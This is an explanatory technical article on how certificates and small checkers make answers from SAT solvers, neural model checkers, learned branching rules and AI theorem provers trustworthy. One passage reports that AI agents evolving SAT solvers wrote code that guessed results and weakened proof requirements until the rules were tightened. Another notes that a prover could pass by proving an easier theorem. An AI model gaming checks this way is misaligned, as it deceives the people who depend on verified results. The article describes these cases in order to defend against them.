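The factors of RSA-896 are easy to check on their own. Other answers need supporting data. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 119 and 84 is 7. Division confirms that 7 divides both, but doesn't rule out a larger common divisor. If the program also supplies the numbers 5 and −7, a reader can check that

5 × 119 − 7 × 84 = 7

Since 5 × 119 − 7 × 84 = 7, any number that divides both 119 and 84 also divides 7, so it can't be larger than 7. The pair 5 and −7 is a *certificate*, extra data that lets a simple program confirm an answer.

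McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2011), in *Certifying Algorithms*, argue that programs should routinely return a certificate with each answer. A certifying algorithm takes an input x and returns an answer y with a certificate w. A separate checker then tests whether w proves that y is right for x. Users need to understand why a valid certificate guarantees the answer and to trust the checker. They don't need to know how the algorithm works, and its code can be secret.

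A proof that a program is correct covers every input in advance, whereas a certificate covers one run. If the algorithm has a bug that affects one input in a million, the checker accepts all the other results and catches the bad one when it occurs. Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, who co-wrote the paper, had encountered such a bug in their software library, LEDA. An early version of its test for planar graphs, which are networks that can be drawn without crossing lines, wrongly rejected some of them. Such a drawing is an obvious certificate that a graph is planar. For many problems, it is harder to find a certificate that no answer exists, such as evidence that a graph cannot be drawn this way.

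Neural networks fit this arrangement well. Nobody can yet prove that a large network always gives right answers, but no such proof is needed when the network supplies a certificate with each answer.

### Proof assistants and the small kernel

A formal proof is a certificate for a mathematical statement, and a proof assistant checks it. Proof assistants are large programs with automatic search procedures, libraries and editors. If a mistake in any part could make the program accept a false theorem, users would have to trust too much code. Proof assistants avoid this by letting only a small core program, the kernel, accept proof steps.

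One way to keep a checked answer independent of the guide comes from Edinburgh LCF, a system that Robin Milner and colleagues built in the 1970s. It treats "theorem" as a protected type of data, which only the functions in its kernel can create. Each function carries out one rule of logic. For example, one takes the theorem "A implies B" and the theorem "A" and returns the theorem "B". If the inputs don't match, it fails. Users can write proof-search programs of any complexity, but these can produce a theorem only by calling the kernel. A bug in a search program can therefore make it fail or prove a theorem the user didn't want, but can't make it produce a false theorem.

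The other approach goes back to Automath, which N. G. de Bruijn began in the late 1960s. The system writes out the complete proof as data, and a small program checks it. The *de Bruijn criterion* requires this checker to be simple enough for people to inspect or reimplement. Lean works this way. A user who distrusts its kernel can run the same proof through an independently written checker, but the proof must be stored and may be very large. LCF doesn't need to keep the proof, because the kernel has already carried out each step, but users then also have to trust the programming language to protect the theorem type.

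HOL Light, a proof assistant in the LCF tradition, has a kernel of about 400 lines. Isabelle also follows the LCF design. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz used it to check Alpöge's map within days of his announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). An AI system had helped find the map, and AI tools helped write the proof that it is a counterexample. Isabelle checked the final definitions, statements and proofs, so the result does not depend on the AI system or the AI tools.

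### A neural network as the certificate

In the examples so far, an AI system helped produce an answer or a proof. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network as the certificate itself. It aims to prove that a chip design always meets its specification, however long it runs. Simulation can't prove this because it covers only some of the possible runs.

One example is a controller for a buffer that holds up to seven packets. The controller adds one packet at each step until the buffer is full, then removes one at each step until it is empty, and repeats. Part of the specification requires the buffer to become full again and again, forever.

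Finding a *ranking function* is enough to prove this. Such a function gives each state of the controller a whole number that falls at every step while the buffer isn't full. Since the numbers can't fall forever, the buffer must eventually fill up. In the example, the number is one more than the number of steps until the buffer is next full. Just after the buffer starts to empty, it holds six packets, so it needs six steps to empty and seven to fill, and the number is 6 + 7 + 1 = 14.

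For larger designs, a small neural network learns the ranking function. The procedure alternates between learning and checking:

1. A simulator runs the design from random states and records individual steps.
2. Training adjusts the network until its numbers obey the rule on every recorded step.
3. A program converts the network to whole-number arithmetic.
4. A solver looks for any possible step of the design on which the converted network breaks the rule. If it finds one, that step joins the training data and the procedure repeats. If no such step exists, the design meets the specification.

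The solver has to check only one step at a time, although the property concerns endless runs. It also covers every state, including those the simulator never visited. In four tasks, the network satisfied the rule on all the training data, but the solver then found a step that broke it.

Giacobbe and colleagues tested the method on 194 tasks from ten hardware designs, with a limit of five hours per task. They compared it with two academic model checkers, ABC and nuXmv, and two commercial ones that they don't name.

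| Tool | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Neural model checking | 180 |
| Commercial tool X | 156 |
| nuXmv | 117 |
| ABC | 57 |
| Commercial tool Y | 0 |

The neural method solved none of the ten tasks based on a VGA display controller because training got stuck, while tool X solved all ten. On a serial-port design, the other three working tools finished every task in under a second, while the neural method took minutes. Giacobbe and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to other designs. But when training failed, the system produced no certificate and made no claim, as a sound system should.

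In the experiment, checking took longer than training on 97 percent of tasks, often by a factor of ten or more. But the certificate removes the need to solve the whole problem without one, which the conventional tools couldn't do in five hours on many of these tasks.

The first version required the ranking rule to hold even in states the design can never reach, where some correct designs break it. In *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2025) had the network also define a set of states that includes every reachable one. The solver checks that the design starts inside this set and never leaves it, so the ranking rule has to hold only there. This also lets the method prove that something bad never happens. The new benchmark has 634 tasks. On those that need both kinds of proof, the method was faster than the leading model checkers 61 percent of the time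 and at least 100 times as fast 43 percent of the time. On tasks that involve only checking whether something bad can happen, it roughly matched the best conventional tools.

### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee holds only if the checker is correct. If a bug makes the checker accept even one wrong answer, a search that tries millions of candidates may well find that answer.

The specification must also match what people mean. "Two whole numbers whose product is RSA-896" sounds like a specification for factoring, but 1 and RSA-896 itself satisfy it. Such gaps are harder to see in more complex statements. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP came with 73,000 lines of Lean, and Lean checked every step. As 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) points out, however, Lean can't check whether the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper, or whether a definition changed when it was formalized.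 People have to check that by reading the statement and its definitions. Some of this checking can also be formal. Ramos and colleagues proved in Isabelle that the entries of their determinant are the partial derivatives of Alpöge's map.

Finally, the answer people use must be exactly the one the checker accepted. In neural model checking, the solver tests the network after it has been converted to whole numbers, because rounding could break a rule that the original obeyed. The certificate is therefore the converted network. Similarly, Lean's guarantee for VP ≠ VNP covers the code, not the accompanying 70-page paper. If a language model summarises a checked proof in English, the summary may still contain errors.

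A learned scorer, a model that estimates how likely an answer is to be correct, can't meet the first condition. Its accuracy is an average over the answers it was tested on, so it may not hold for answers from a different source. Even an exact calculation has this weakness if it tests only part of the specification. For example, the factors of RSA-896 end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, which has the same last three digits as RSA-896. A random pair of whole numbers passes this test about once in 2,500 tries, so it catches most accidental errors. But a hostile guide can pass it every time by proposing any two numbers that end in 001 and 391. Full multiplication rejects any pair whose product isn't RSA-896. A scorer can still be useful as part of the guide, where its mistakes only make the search take longer.

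## Showing that no answer exists

Showing that no answer exists is harder than showing that one does, because a single checked answer is enough to prove existence, while each rejection rules out only one candidate. If the last number in the list puzzle's target were −67 instead of −68, no four-step program would produce the list. A search that only tests finished programs would have to reject all 10,000 of them to establish this.

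A guide that only changes the order of the tests doesn't affect the conclusion, since the same 10,000 programs fail in any order. But if the guide discards every program containing "reverse" based on a prediction, the search reports that no program exists for either target. The two reports look the same, but only the one for the target ending in −67 is correct, because every answer for the original target contains "reverse".

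*Pruning* means dropping a branch without searching it. It is safe only if a proof shows that the branch contains no answer, as when two 7s share a row in Sudoku. A prediction is not enough, even a very accurate one. If a guide is right about 99.9 percent of the branches it discards and its errors are independent, then after 1,000 discarded branches there is only a 37 percent chance that it was right about all of them. A search also doesn't prove that no answer exists if it stops because time ran out or because a language model had no more suggestions.

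When no answer exists, ordering the children of a node usually saves little, because the search has to rule out all of them. But a guide can still help by choosing which variable to split on, because that changes the tree the search has to cover.

### A SAT solver, step by step

The brackets in a satisfiability (SAT) formula are called *clauses*, and each needs at least one true term. This formula has six clauses and five variables:

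```
1: x or a
2: x or not a or b
3: x or not b
4: not x or c
5: not x or not c or d
6: not x or not d
```

Most modern SAT solvers use *conflict-driven clause learning*, or CDCL. The solver assigns a value to a variable, then *propagates* the consequences: if all but one of a clause's terms are false, the remaining term must be true. If every term of some clause is false, there is a conflict, and the solver identifies which values caused it, adds a clause that forbids that combination, and backtracks.

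Suppose the solver starts by making x false. Clause 1 forces a to be true and clause 3 forces b to be false, so clause 2 fails. Making x false was enough to cause this conflict, so the solver learns the one-term clause "x" and goes back to the start. Now x must be true. Clause 4 forces c to be true, clause 6 forces d to be false, and clause 5 fails. The solver has no choice left to undo, so the formula is unsatisfiable. It has ruled out all 32 ways to set the variables after one choice and two conflicts.

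A solver that starts with a, c and b has more work to do:

```
choose a = true, then c = true, then b = true
  3 forces x, 6 forces not d, 5 fails
  learn 7: not x or not c     (undo b)
  7 forces not x, 3 forces not b, 2 fails
  learn 8: x or not a         (undo c)
  8 forces x, 4 forces c, 7 fails
  learn 9: not x              (undo a)
  9 forces not x, 1 forces a, 8 fails
no choices left: unsatisfiable
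```

This refutation takes four conflicts instead of two, but it is just as valid, because the learned clauses don't depend on the solver's guesses. Clause 7, for example, follows from clauses 5 and 6 alone. If x and c were both true, clause 6 would make d false, so clause 5 would fail. Adding clause 7 therefore removes no solutions, whatever values the solver was trying when it found the clause. A learned guide can choose variables in any way without making the conclusion less reliable.

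Some formulas are hard for CDCL no matter which variables it chooses. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) gives the example of XOR constraints, which specify whether an odd or even number of variables in a group are true. CDCL can need exponentially long refutations for these, while a method from linear algebra solves them in polynomial time.

Discarding a branch because of a prediction, however, can lead a solver to report wrongly that no solution exists. Suppose a guide predicts, after the first conflict, that no solution has x true. A solver that trusts this prediction will call the formula unsatisfiable both with and without clause 6. Without clause 6, that answer is wrong, because the formula has a solution in which x, c and d are all true.

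### Refutations that a small program can check

Modern solvers contain tens of thousands of lines of code, so even one designed to prune only safely can have bugs. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) found a bug in z3, a widely used solver that also handles arithmetic and sets. The bug appears when z3 has to find a subset B of {0, 1, 2, 3} that contains 0 and whose union with itself has four members. The full set is a solution, but z3 returns "unsatisfiable".

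A solver can support that answer with a certificate, and the clauses it learns supply most of one. Here is a certificate for the shorter run above:

```
7: x          using 1, 3, 2
8: (empty)    using 7, 4, 6, 5
```

To test a line, the checker assumes that the new clause is false and propagates through the listed clauses in order. It accepts the line only if the last listed clause fails. For line 7, it sets "x" to false, derives "a" from clause 1 and "not b" from clause 3, and finds that clause 2 fails. An empty clause has no terms that could be true, so a valid derivation of it proves the formula unsatisfiable.

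This check catches the unsafe guide. To close the second branch of the formula without clause 6, the solver would have to justify the clause "not x". The checker would assume x, get c from clause 4 and d from clause 5, and find no conflict, so it would reject the proof.

The usual format for these proofs is DRAT, short for "deletion resolution asymmetric tautology". Heule (2016), in *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker*, describes each step as the addition or deletion of a clause. Deletions reduce the checker's work. Some solver techniques need to add clauses that don't follow logically from the earlier ones, and the format allows these additions only if they can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

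A DRAT proof doesn't list the earlier clauses that justify a new one, so the checker has to search for them. *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* (2021) estimates that this typically takes about twice as long as solving the original problem. An LRAT proof lists the clauses, as in the example above, and the time needed to check it is negligible by comparison. In *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016), the solver writes a DRAT proof, a fast program adds the missing information, and a formally verified checker tests the result, so users don't have to trust the solver or the fast program.

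A checker can be both formally verified and fast. Philipp had AI agents write an LRAT checker in Rust, along with a machine-checked proof that it is sound. On proofs of up to 4.6 gigabytes, it was as fast as a leading unverified checker when both used one thread, and took 38% as long when it used eight.

SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* requires every solver in the main track to supply certificates for both satisfiable and unsatisfiable answers. *SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) reported no wrong certificates, but the checkers ran out of time on some. A timeout leaves the answer unconfirmed but doesn't show that it is wrong. The same is true of the roughly 270 proofs from one solver that failed the check in *DRAT-based Bit-Vector Proofs in CVC4* (2019).

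Producing proofs can also restrict the choice of solver. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology won the 2026 competition's 32-core track with a parallel solver called Mallob (KIT, 2026). The institute also entered a version that checked proofs as it ran. That version used different underlying solvers and did much worse overall, though its results were more trustworthy.

### Solvers written by AI

Certificates make it possible to use a solver whose code nobody has reviewed. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the code of five solvers from the 2024 competition and had them revise it over 70 rounds. Each new version had to compile, pass simple tests and produce valid answers and DRAT proofs before its speed counted. The best version solved 347 problems from the 2025 competition, while that year's winner solved 334 on the same hardware.

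In early experiments without fixed rules, the agents also wrote code that stopped early and guessed whether a formula was satisfiable, and some of their edits weakened the proof requirements. Many of the resulting solvers failed the checks. Yu and colleagues then banned this kind of guessing and made proofs mandatory.

Green and colleagues instead had an AI agent write solvers from scratch, each for one family of similar formulas. They did this for 189 families, at an average cost of $37 per solver. One solver recognizes formulas that describe placing rooks on a chessboard, and proves that there are more rooks than the rows can hold. A general-purpose solver has to work with the variables and clauses without the information that they describe a chessboard.

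Each solver's score was its average running time on formulas not used during development, with an unsolved formula counted as twice the time limit. The baseline for each family of formulas was whichever of four recent competition winners had done best on the training formulas. The new solvers beat the baseline on 121 of the 189 families. On average, they improved the score by a factor of 12 excluding the time to check proofs and 5 including it. In one family, the solver's score was 917 times better than the baseline's without checking time but more than three times worse with it, because it quickly wrote proofs that took a very long time to check.

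Green and colleagues also ran the solvers on families they weren't designed for. The checkers rejected only seven combinations of solver and family, six of them because of a bug in a program that prepares proofs for checking. The seventh rejection revealed an error in a solver. The solver read long lines in 64-kilobyte blocks and sometimes lost a minus sign at the boundary between blocks. This turned "not x" into "x", so the resulting proof applied to the altered formula and couldn't be used for the original.

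### Branch and bound

An optimization problem combines both kinds of claim. To show that an answer is the best, a program has to find it and prove that no better one exists.

For example, suppose a bag can hold 8 kilograms and there are three objects to choose from:

| Object | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 kg | 60 |
| B | 4 kg | 34 |
| C | 3 kg | 24 |

*Branch and bound* starts with a *relaxation*, an easier version of the problem that drops some of its rules. Here the relaxation allows fractions of objects, so the best load is all of A and three-quarters of B, worth 85.5. No load of whole objects can be worth more, because the relaxation allows all of those loads too.

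The program now splits on B, the object it had to cut. Without B, the best load is all of A and C, worth 84. With B, the relaxation gives B and four-fifths of A, worth 82. Every whole load that includes B is therefore worth at most 82, so the program can drop that branch. After examining three nodes, it has proved that 84 is the best possible value. Splitting on C first would take five nodes and give the same result.

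A predicted bound would not be safe. If a model estimated that a branch was worth at most 80 when it contained a load worth 90, the program could discard the best answer. But the model can safely suggest good loads, because the program can check their weight and value. Each load that beats the best so far makes it easier to rule out other branches.

### Learning which variable to branch on

The same method solves mixed-integer linear programs, which have linear costs and constraints and require some variables to be whole numbers. The choice of variable to split on affects the size of the tree. *Strong branching* tries every candidate by solving the relaxations on both sides of the split, then picks the variable that tightens the bounds most. It usually produces very small trees, but the trials take a long time.

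Gasse, Ferroni and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network to imitate strong branching without running the trials. They recorded 100,000 strong-branching decisions for each of four types of problem. One type was set covering, which asks for the collection of sets with the lowest total weight that includes every required item. On new set-covering problems, the network's first choice matched a top choice of strong branching 65.5 percent of the time.

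On medium-sized set-covering problems, strong branching took an average of 411 seconds, the default rule in SCIP, an open-source solver, took 60 seconds, and the network took 42 seconds. On the largest problems of another type, the network solved 29 out of 100, while SCIP's rule solved 42. In both cases, the network only chose which variable to branch on, and SCIP still had to prove that it could drop a branch.

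Gasse and colleagues also found that a larger network made slightly better decisions but increased the total time. Bayramoğlu, Nemhauser and Sahinidis (2026) used a much smaller model in *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching*. Their model for set covering adds up weighted measurements of each variable, including squares and products, and has about 1,600 parameters instead of the network's 64,000. In their tests, it matched strong branching's choice 57.8 percent of the time, compared with 62.4 percent for the network.

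The table gives averages for medium-sized set-covering problems. The last column is the total time divided by the number of nodes, so it includes the solver's other work.

| Branching guide | Nodes | Total time | Time per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, ordinary processor | 2,337 | 40 s | 17 ms |
| Network, graphics processor | 1,932 | 48 s | 25 ms |
| Network, ordinary processor | 1,932 | 125 s | 65 ms |

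The network produced smaller trees, but the small model finished sooner. Unless it ran on a graphics processor, the network was slower than SCIP's default rule, which took 60 seconds with no learned guide. The small models were faster than SCIP on average for all four types of problem, though they solved slightly fewer of the largest problems of one type within the hour than SCIP did.

### Choosing splits in neural-network verification

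Neural-network verification often involves checking whether any input in a given range can make a network do something unwanted. Finding one such input shows that the network can fail, but to show that it is safe, the verifier has to prove that no such input exists.

Many networks use units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once the verifier fixes which of these two cases applies to each unit, the rest of the problem is linear and easy to solve. But a network with N ReLUs has up to 2^N combinations of cases, so the verifier splits on one unit at a time and tries to rule out many combinations at once.

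Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, illustrate this with two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, and a network that computes

y = −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The verifier has to determine whether y can be −0.5 or less. If it splits on the first ReLU, one case has x₁ ≤ 0. Then x₁ − x₂ can't be positive either, so both units output zero, y is zero, and the verifier can close the branch. Splitting on the second ReLU first wouldn't close either branch, and in the case x₁ ≤ x₂ it would leave the first ReLU undecided.

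Swisa and Katz trained a reinforcement-learning policy to choose which unit to split and which of its cases to try first. The policy's inputs include the known bounds on each unit, the depth in the tree, and the scores that existing hand-written rules give each candidate. It first learned from runs that used those rules, then from its own attempts. Each choice received a penalty equal to the number of splits below it divided by the maximum possible number. With ten undecided units, a full subtree has 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 splits, so a choice that closed the branch after 31 splits would receive a penalty of about 0.03.

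They added the policy to the verifier Marabou and compared it with three hand-written rules. Polarity prefers units whose possible inputs are most evenly balanced around zero. BaBSR estimates how much a split will tighten the bounds, and Pseudo-Impact uses the effects of earlier splits. Every method used Pseudo-Impact for the first three levels of the tree.

The tests used neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance. One set of queries concerned the networks' safety rules, and the other tested whether small changes to an input could alter a network's advice. Swisa and Katz trained a separate policy for each set on about 5 percent of its queries. The table covers the remaining queries, with a limit of one hour each. Unsolved queries count as an hour in the averages, and iterations are passes through Marabou's main loop.

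| Method | Safety: solved of 170 | Average time | Average iterations | Small changes: solved of 2,970 | Average time | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 147 | 693 s | 839,000 | 2,848 | 328 s | 236,000 |
| Polarity | 143 | 771 s | 795,000 | 2,826 | 349 s | 223,000 |
| BaBSR | 145 | 776 s | 779,000 | 2,794 | 377 s | 266,000 |
| Pseudo-Impact | 107 | 1,347 s | 1,184,000 | 2,407 | 750 s | 733,000 |

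The learned policy solved the most queries in both sets, but its lead over the best hand-written rule was small. Its average time was 10 percent lower than Polarity's on the safety queries and 6 percent lower on the others. According to the abstract, the policy also reduced the number of iterations, but it needed more iterations than Polarity in both sets and more than BaBSR on the safety queries.

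Swisa and Katz don't report the policy's running time separately, but the total times include it. On the safety queries, dividing total time by iterations gives about 0.83 milliseconds per iteration for the policy and 0.97 for Polarity. Even with its running time included, the policy's advantage therefore came from faster iterations rather than fewer. The figures don't show why the iterations were faster.

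Training took about two hours for each policy. Compared with Polarity, the policies saved a total of about 3.7 hours on the 170 safety queries and 17 hours on the 2,970 others, so training would save time overall only for someone with many queries about the same or similar networks.

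## Language models as guides in formal proof and planning

A SAT solver can list every variable it might branch on, but in formal proof the next step can be any text that the proof assistant will run, so the guide has to generate the options as well as rank them. Language models can do both and have made much harder problems solvable, but the search is no longer complete because it does not keep every option.

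### Goals, tactics and AND-OR trees

An unfinished proof in Lean has one or more *goals*, each a statement still to prove together with the hypotheses available for proving it. A *tactic* is a command that changes the goals. It may carry out one step of logic or run a whole algorithm, as `linarith` does when it looks for a proof by linear arithmetic.

Suppose the theorem is that if P and Q are both true, then Q is true and so is "R or P". Here is a search for a proof, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or":

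```
goal 0:  P ∧ Q → Q ∧ (R ∨ P)
  intro h
goal 1:  Q ∧ (R ∨ P)            given h: P ∧ Q
  constructor                   (needs goals 2 and 3)
  |-- goal 2:  Q
  |     exact h.2               proved
  |-- goal 3:  R ∨ P
        left   ->  goal 4:  R   stuck
        right  ->  goal 5:  P
                   exact h.1    proved
```

The tactic `intro h` turns the assumption into a hypothesis named h, and `constructor` splits the conclusion into two goals. The proof needs both, so they are the children of an *AND node*, which succeeds only if all its children do. Goal 3 is an *OR node*, which succeeds if any of its children does. The search can use `left` and try to prove R, or use `right` and try to prove P. In the list puzzle and in Sudoku, every node was an OR node.

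Here the search tries `left` first. Lean accepts it, because proving R would prove "R or P", but nothing in h helps prove R. The search eventually gives up on goal 4, goes back to goal 3 and tries `right`. It keeps its proof of goal 2 throughout.

Searching for a proof of each goal separately can save a lot of work. If each of two goals needs three tactics and there are ten options at every step, the separate searches cover at most 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 sequences. A single search for a six-step sequence that proves both goals could cover 1,000,000, because it would retry every attempt at the second goal after every attempt at the first.

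### From leanCoP to HyperTree Proof Search

Provers searched trees like this long before they used language models. One example is leanCoP, a prover for first-order logic that is unrelated to Lean. According to *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (2018), its core procedure fits in seven lines of code. It assumes that the conjecture is false and tries to reach a contradiction on every branch. To close a branch that contains the statement A, it looks for a clause that contains "not A". Any other statements in that clause open new branches, all of which it must also close. The choice of clause is an OR node, and the new branches form an AND node. leanCoP searches depth-first with iterative deepening, so it is complete.

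In *Machine Learning Guidance and Proof Certification for Connection Tableaux*, Färber, Kaliszyk and Urban (2018) used a simple statistical model to guide the prover leanCoP. The model, trained on earlier proofs, estimates which clauses are likely to be useful, and leanCoP tries those first, so the model changes only the order of the search.

Färber and colleagues also describe an option called *restricted backtracking*, which sacrifices completeness. With it, the prover never tries a second way to close a branch it has already closed. Suppose it must find a number x that is both prime and even, given that 3 is prime, 2 is prime and 2 is even. If it closes "x is prime" with x = 3, it can't prove that 3 is even, and it won't go back to try 2. Still, they report that the prover solves significantly more problems of several kinds with this option, because it spends less time on alternatives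 that wouldn't have helped.

Later versions of leanCoP replaced iterative deepening. *Prolog Technology Reinforcement Learning Prover* (2020) describes two that use Monte Carlo tree search, which makes many passes through the tree. Each pass starts at the root and picks a child at every node, balancing a preference for high estimated value against a preference for few previous visits. The search then evaluates the node it reaches and updates the estimates on the way back up.

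In 2022 Guillaume Lample and colleagues combined this kind of search with a language model in HyperTree Proof Search. The model proposed tactics, the search tracked which goals had to succeed together, and the model kept training on the proofs the search found. The system proved 41.0 percent of miniF2F-test, a set of 244 competition problems written as formal statements. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report this figure in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, where they compare it with their own system, AlphaProof.

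### AlphaProof

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It takes the current goals as text, generates six candidate tactics, and estimates how many more tactics the proof will need. Lean runs the candidates, and the search discards any that fail and merges those that lead to the same state.

The estimate counts only the longest branch. In the example, goal 1 needs four more tactics in total, but its longest branch has three: `constructor`, `right` and `exact h.1`. Hubert and colleagues chose this measure because it rewards splitting a goal into parts of similar difficulty. At an AND node, the search favours the unproved goal that looks hardest. This reduces the time wasted on the other goals if the hardest one turns out to be impossible.

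AlphaProof's network first trained on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. The network needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so a version of Google's Gemini model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements, with many versions of each problem. A mistranslated problem can still be useful for training, because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

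A scheduler decides which problems to attempt and chooses at random whether to look for a proof or a disproof. It gives more weight to new problems and those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. In the settings that Hubert and colleagues list, a problem that stays unsolved after repeated attempts gets a tenth of that weight, and one that AlphaProof always proves gets a thousandth. Searches start with a limit of 250 passes, which rises by 17 percent for each recent failure on the problem, up to 16,000. These settings counter the tendency of easy problems to take over the training data, although failed attempts still contribute nothing to the network's training.

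For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training after it receives the problem, a method called *test-time reinforcement learning*. Gemini generates hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalizations and possible lemmas, and a copy of the network trains on these and the original. The table shows the share of problems solved with different amounts of computing on TPUs, Google's AI processors. The middle column covers 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the last covers 189 from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates.

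| Average computing per problem | miniF2F-test | Past olympiads | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching 360 times as long raised AlphaProof's solve rate on the olympiad problems by about ten percentage points. Test-time training, which used 1,000 times as much computing as the longer search, added about 15 more. These figures exclude the original training, which took about 80,000 TPU-days, and the translation of the problems, which took about 100,000. Even with the largest computing budget, AlphaProof solved 73 percent of the algebra problems from past olympiads but only 20 percent of the combinatorics problems.

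At the 2024 olympiad, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four of them asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini generated 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof disproved 99 percent of the wrong candidates for problem 1 and 98 percent for problem 2, with at most ten minutes of search for each, but only 7 percent for problem 6. A disproof is a proof of the statement's negation, so Lean can check it like any other proof. If the search finds neither a proof nor a disproof, the candidate remains undecided.

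AlphaProof proved problems 1, 2 and 6 after two to three days of test-time training for each. Only five human contestants had solved problem 6. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold, and left both combinatorics problems unsolved. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the result in July 2024 as the first by an AI at silver-medal level.

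### Reap

AlphaProof's training is too expensive for most university groups. In November 2026, Wang, Ren and colleagues released a smaller open system along the same lines, which they describe in *REAP* (2026). Its search program, Reap, runs inside Lean, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Reaper-1, guides the search.

On each pass, the search picks the tactic a at state s with the highest value of

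γ^(−V − 1) + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here V is the negative of the estimated number of tactics needed to finish, including a. P is the weight the model gives a relative to the other options, N is the number of visits to the state, n is the number of times the search has chosen a in that state, and γ is 0.99. The factor c starts near zero and rises slowly with N.

The first term favours short proofs. If three more tactics would be needed after a, then V = −4 and the term is 0.99³, or 0.97. With 20 more tactics it would be 0.82. The second term favours options the search has rarely tried. Reap sets the first term to zero for an untried option, so only the second term counts towards its score. If a state has six options with equal preferences, then after 100 visits to the state, c is about 0.032 and an untried option scores only 0.032 × (1/6) × 10, or 0.05. The search therefore keeps following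 tactics that already look good. If there were still six options after 1,000 visits, the untried one would score 1.44 and the search would choose it.

At an AND node, one minus the first term replaces the first term, so the hardest goal gets priority. Reap creates an AND node only if the goals share no undetermined values. If one goal requires x to be prime and another requires the same x to be even, Reap keeps them in a single state, which avoids the mistake in the leanCoP example.

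Once every necessary goal has a proof, the search marks the root of the tree as solved. The marks in the tree can be wrong, however, because a tactic may have postponed part of its work or added auxiliary definitions. Reap therefore restores the original theorem, reruns the chosen tactics from the start, and passes the complete proof through Lean's ordinary checks. AlphaProof has a similar safeguard. While it works on one goal, it temporarily closes the others with a placeholder axiom that would prove anything. The final proof goes through the standard Lean program, and an additional check confirms that it relies only on Lean's three usual axioms.

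Reap proved 195 of the 244 problems in miniF2F-test (79.9 percent), with 32 searches per problem and up to 8,192 passes per search. Cutting the limit to 512 passes, a sixteenth as many, reduced the total only to 188. When Wang and colleagues fixed the value estimate at zero, the system still proved 193 problems, but its proofs were slightly longer.

A separate model with 8 billion parameters picks eight possibly relevant facts from Mathlib for Reaper-1 at each state. It is larger than the prover it assists but takes only about 9 percent of the running time. Replacing it with a hand-written rule cut the result to 75.8 percent, and another rule cut it to 67.6 percent.

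On the 151 problems that three versions of the model all solved, reinforcement learning reduced the average tree from 2,368 nodes to 119. But the later model packs several operations into one tactic. Over the full benchmark, Lean ran 76 percent fewer tactics but spent 15 percent more time running them, so node counts alone are a misleading measure of the savings. The training penalized each tactic by one unit, however long it took to run, which gave the model an incentive to combine them.

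### Finding the right lemma

To use a lemma, a model must produce its name, and Mathlib is too large to fit in a prompt. Most retrieval systems look for library entries whose wording resembles the goal. The search in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) also follows the links between entries. Each node in its graph is a Mathlib definition or theorem, not a step in a proof, with an arrow to every entry it uses.

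The system first finds entries that resemble the goal and gives each a share of a total score. It then repeatedly passes part of each entry's score along its arrows and returns the rest to the starting entries. A lemma that several of the starting entries depend on receives score from all of them, even if its wording looks nothing like the goal. Finally, a language model compares the best candidates with the goal and reranks them.

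In a test with 810 queries, the search tool returned the right entry among its top 100 results 94.7 percent of the time, compared with 82.7 percent for the best earlier system. Collecting everything a proof needs is much harder. For 69 research-level theorems, the top 50 results contained a complete set of the main lemmas for some known proof 44.2 percent of the time, up from 41.3 percent. When Xu and colleagues gave the tool to a language model that writes and revises proofs, the model's success rate was up to 10 points higher than with the earlier system and up to 40 points higher than with no search tool.

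### Writing the whole proof at once

In many recent provers, the model reasons about the theorem at length in ordinary language and then writes a complete proof for Lean to check, instead of searching a tree of tactics. If the proof fails, the program samples another. This is the repeated sampling described earlier, with a whole proof as the path. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao et al., 2026) counts an attempt as correct only if it compiles, has no gaps and contains the target statement word for word. Without that last condition, the model could prove an easier theorem instead.

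Some of the training data for Pythagoras-Prover was never checked by Lean. A model wrote variants of known problems, the prover wrote a proof of each, and a quick check confirmed only that the proof referred to the right statement. In a random sample of 2,000 of these proofs, 87.8 percent were valid. The invalid proofs could affect only the learned guide, not Lean's checking.

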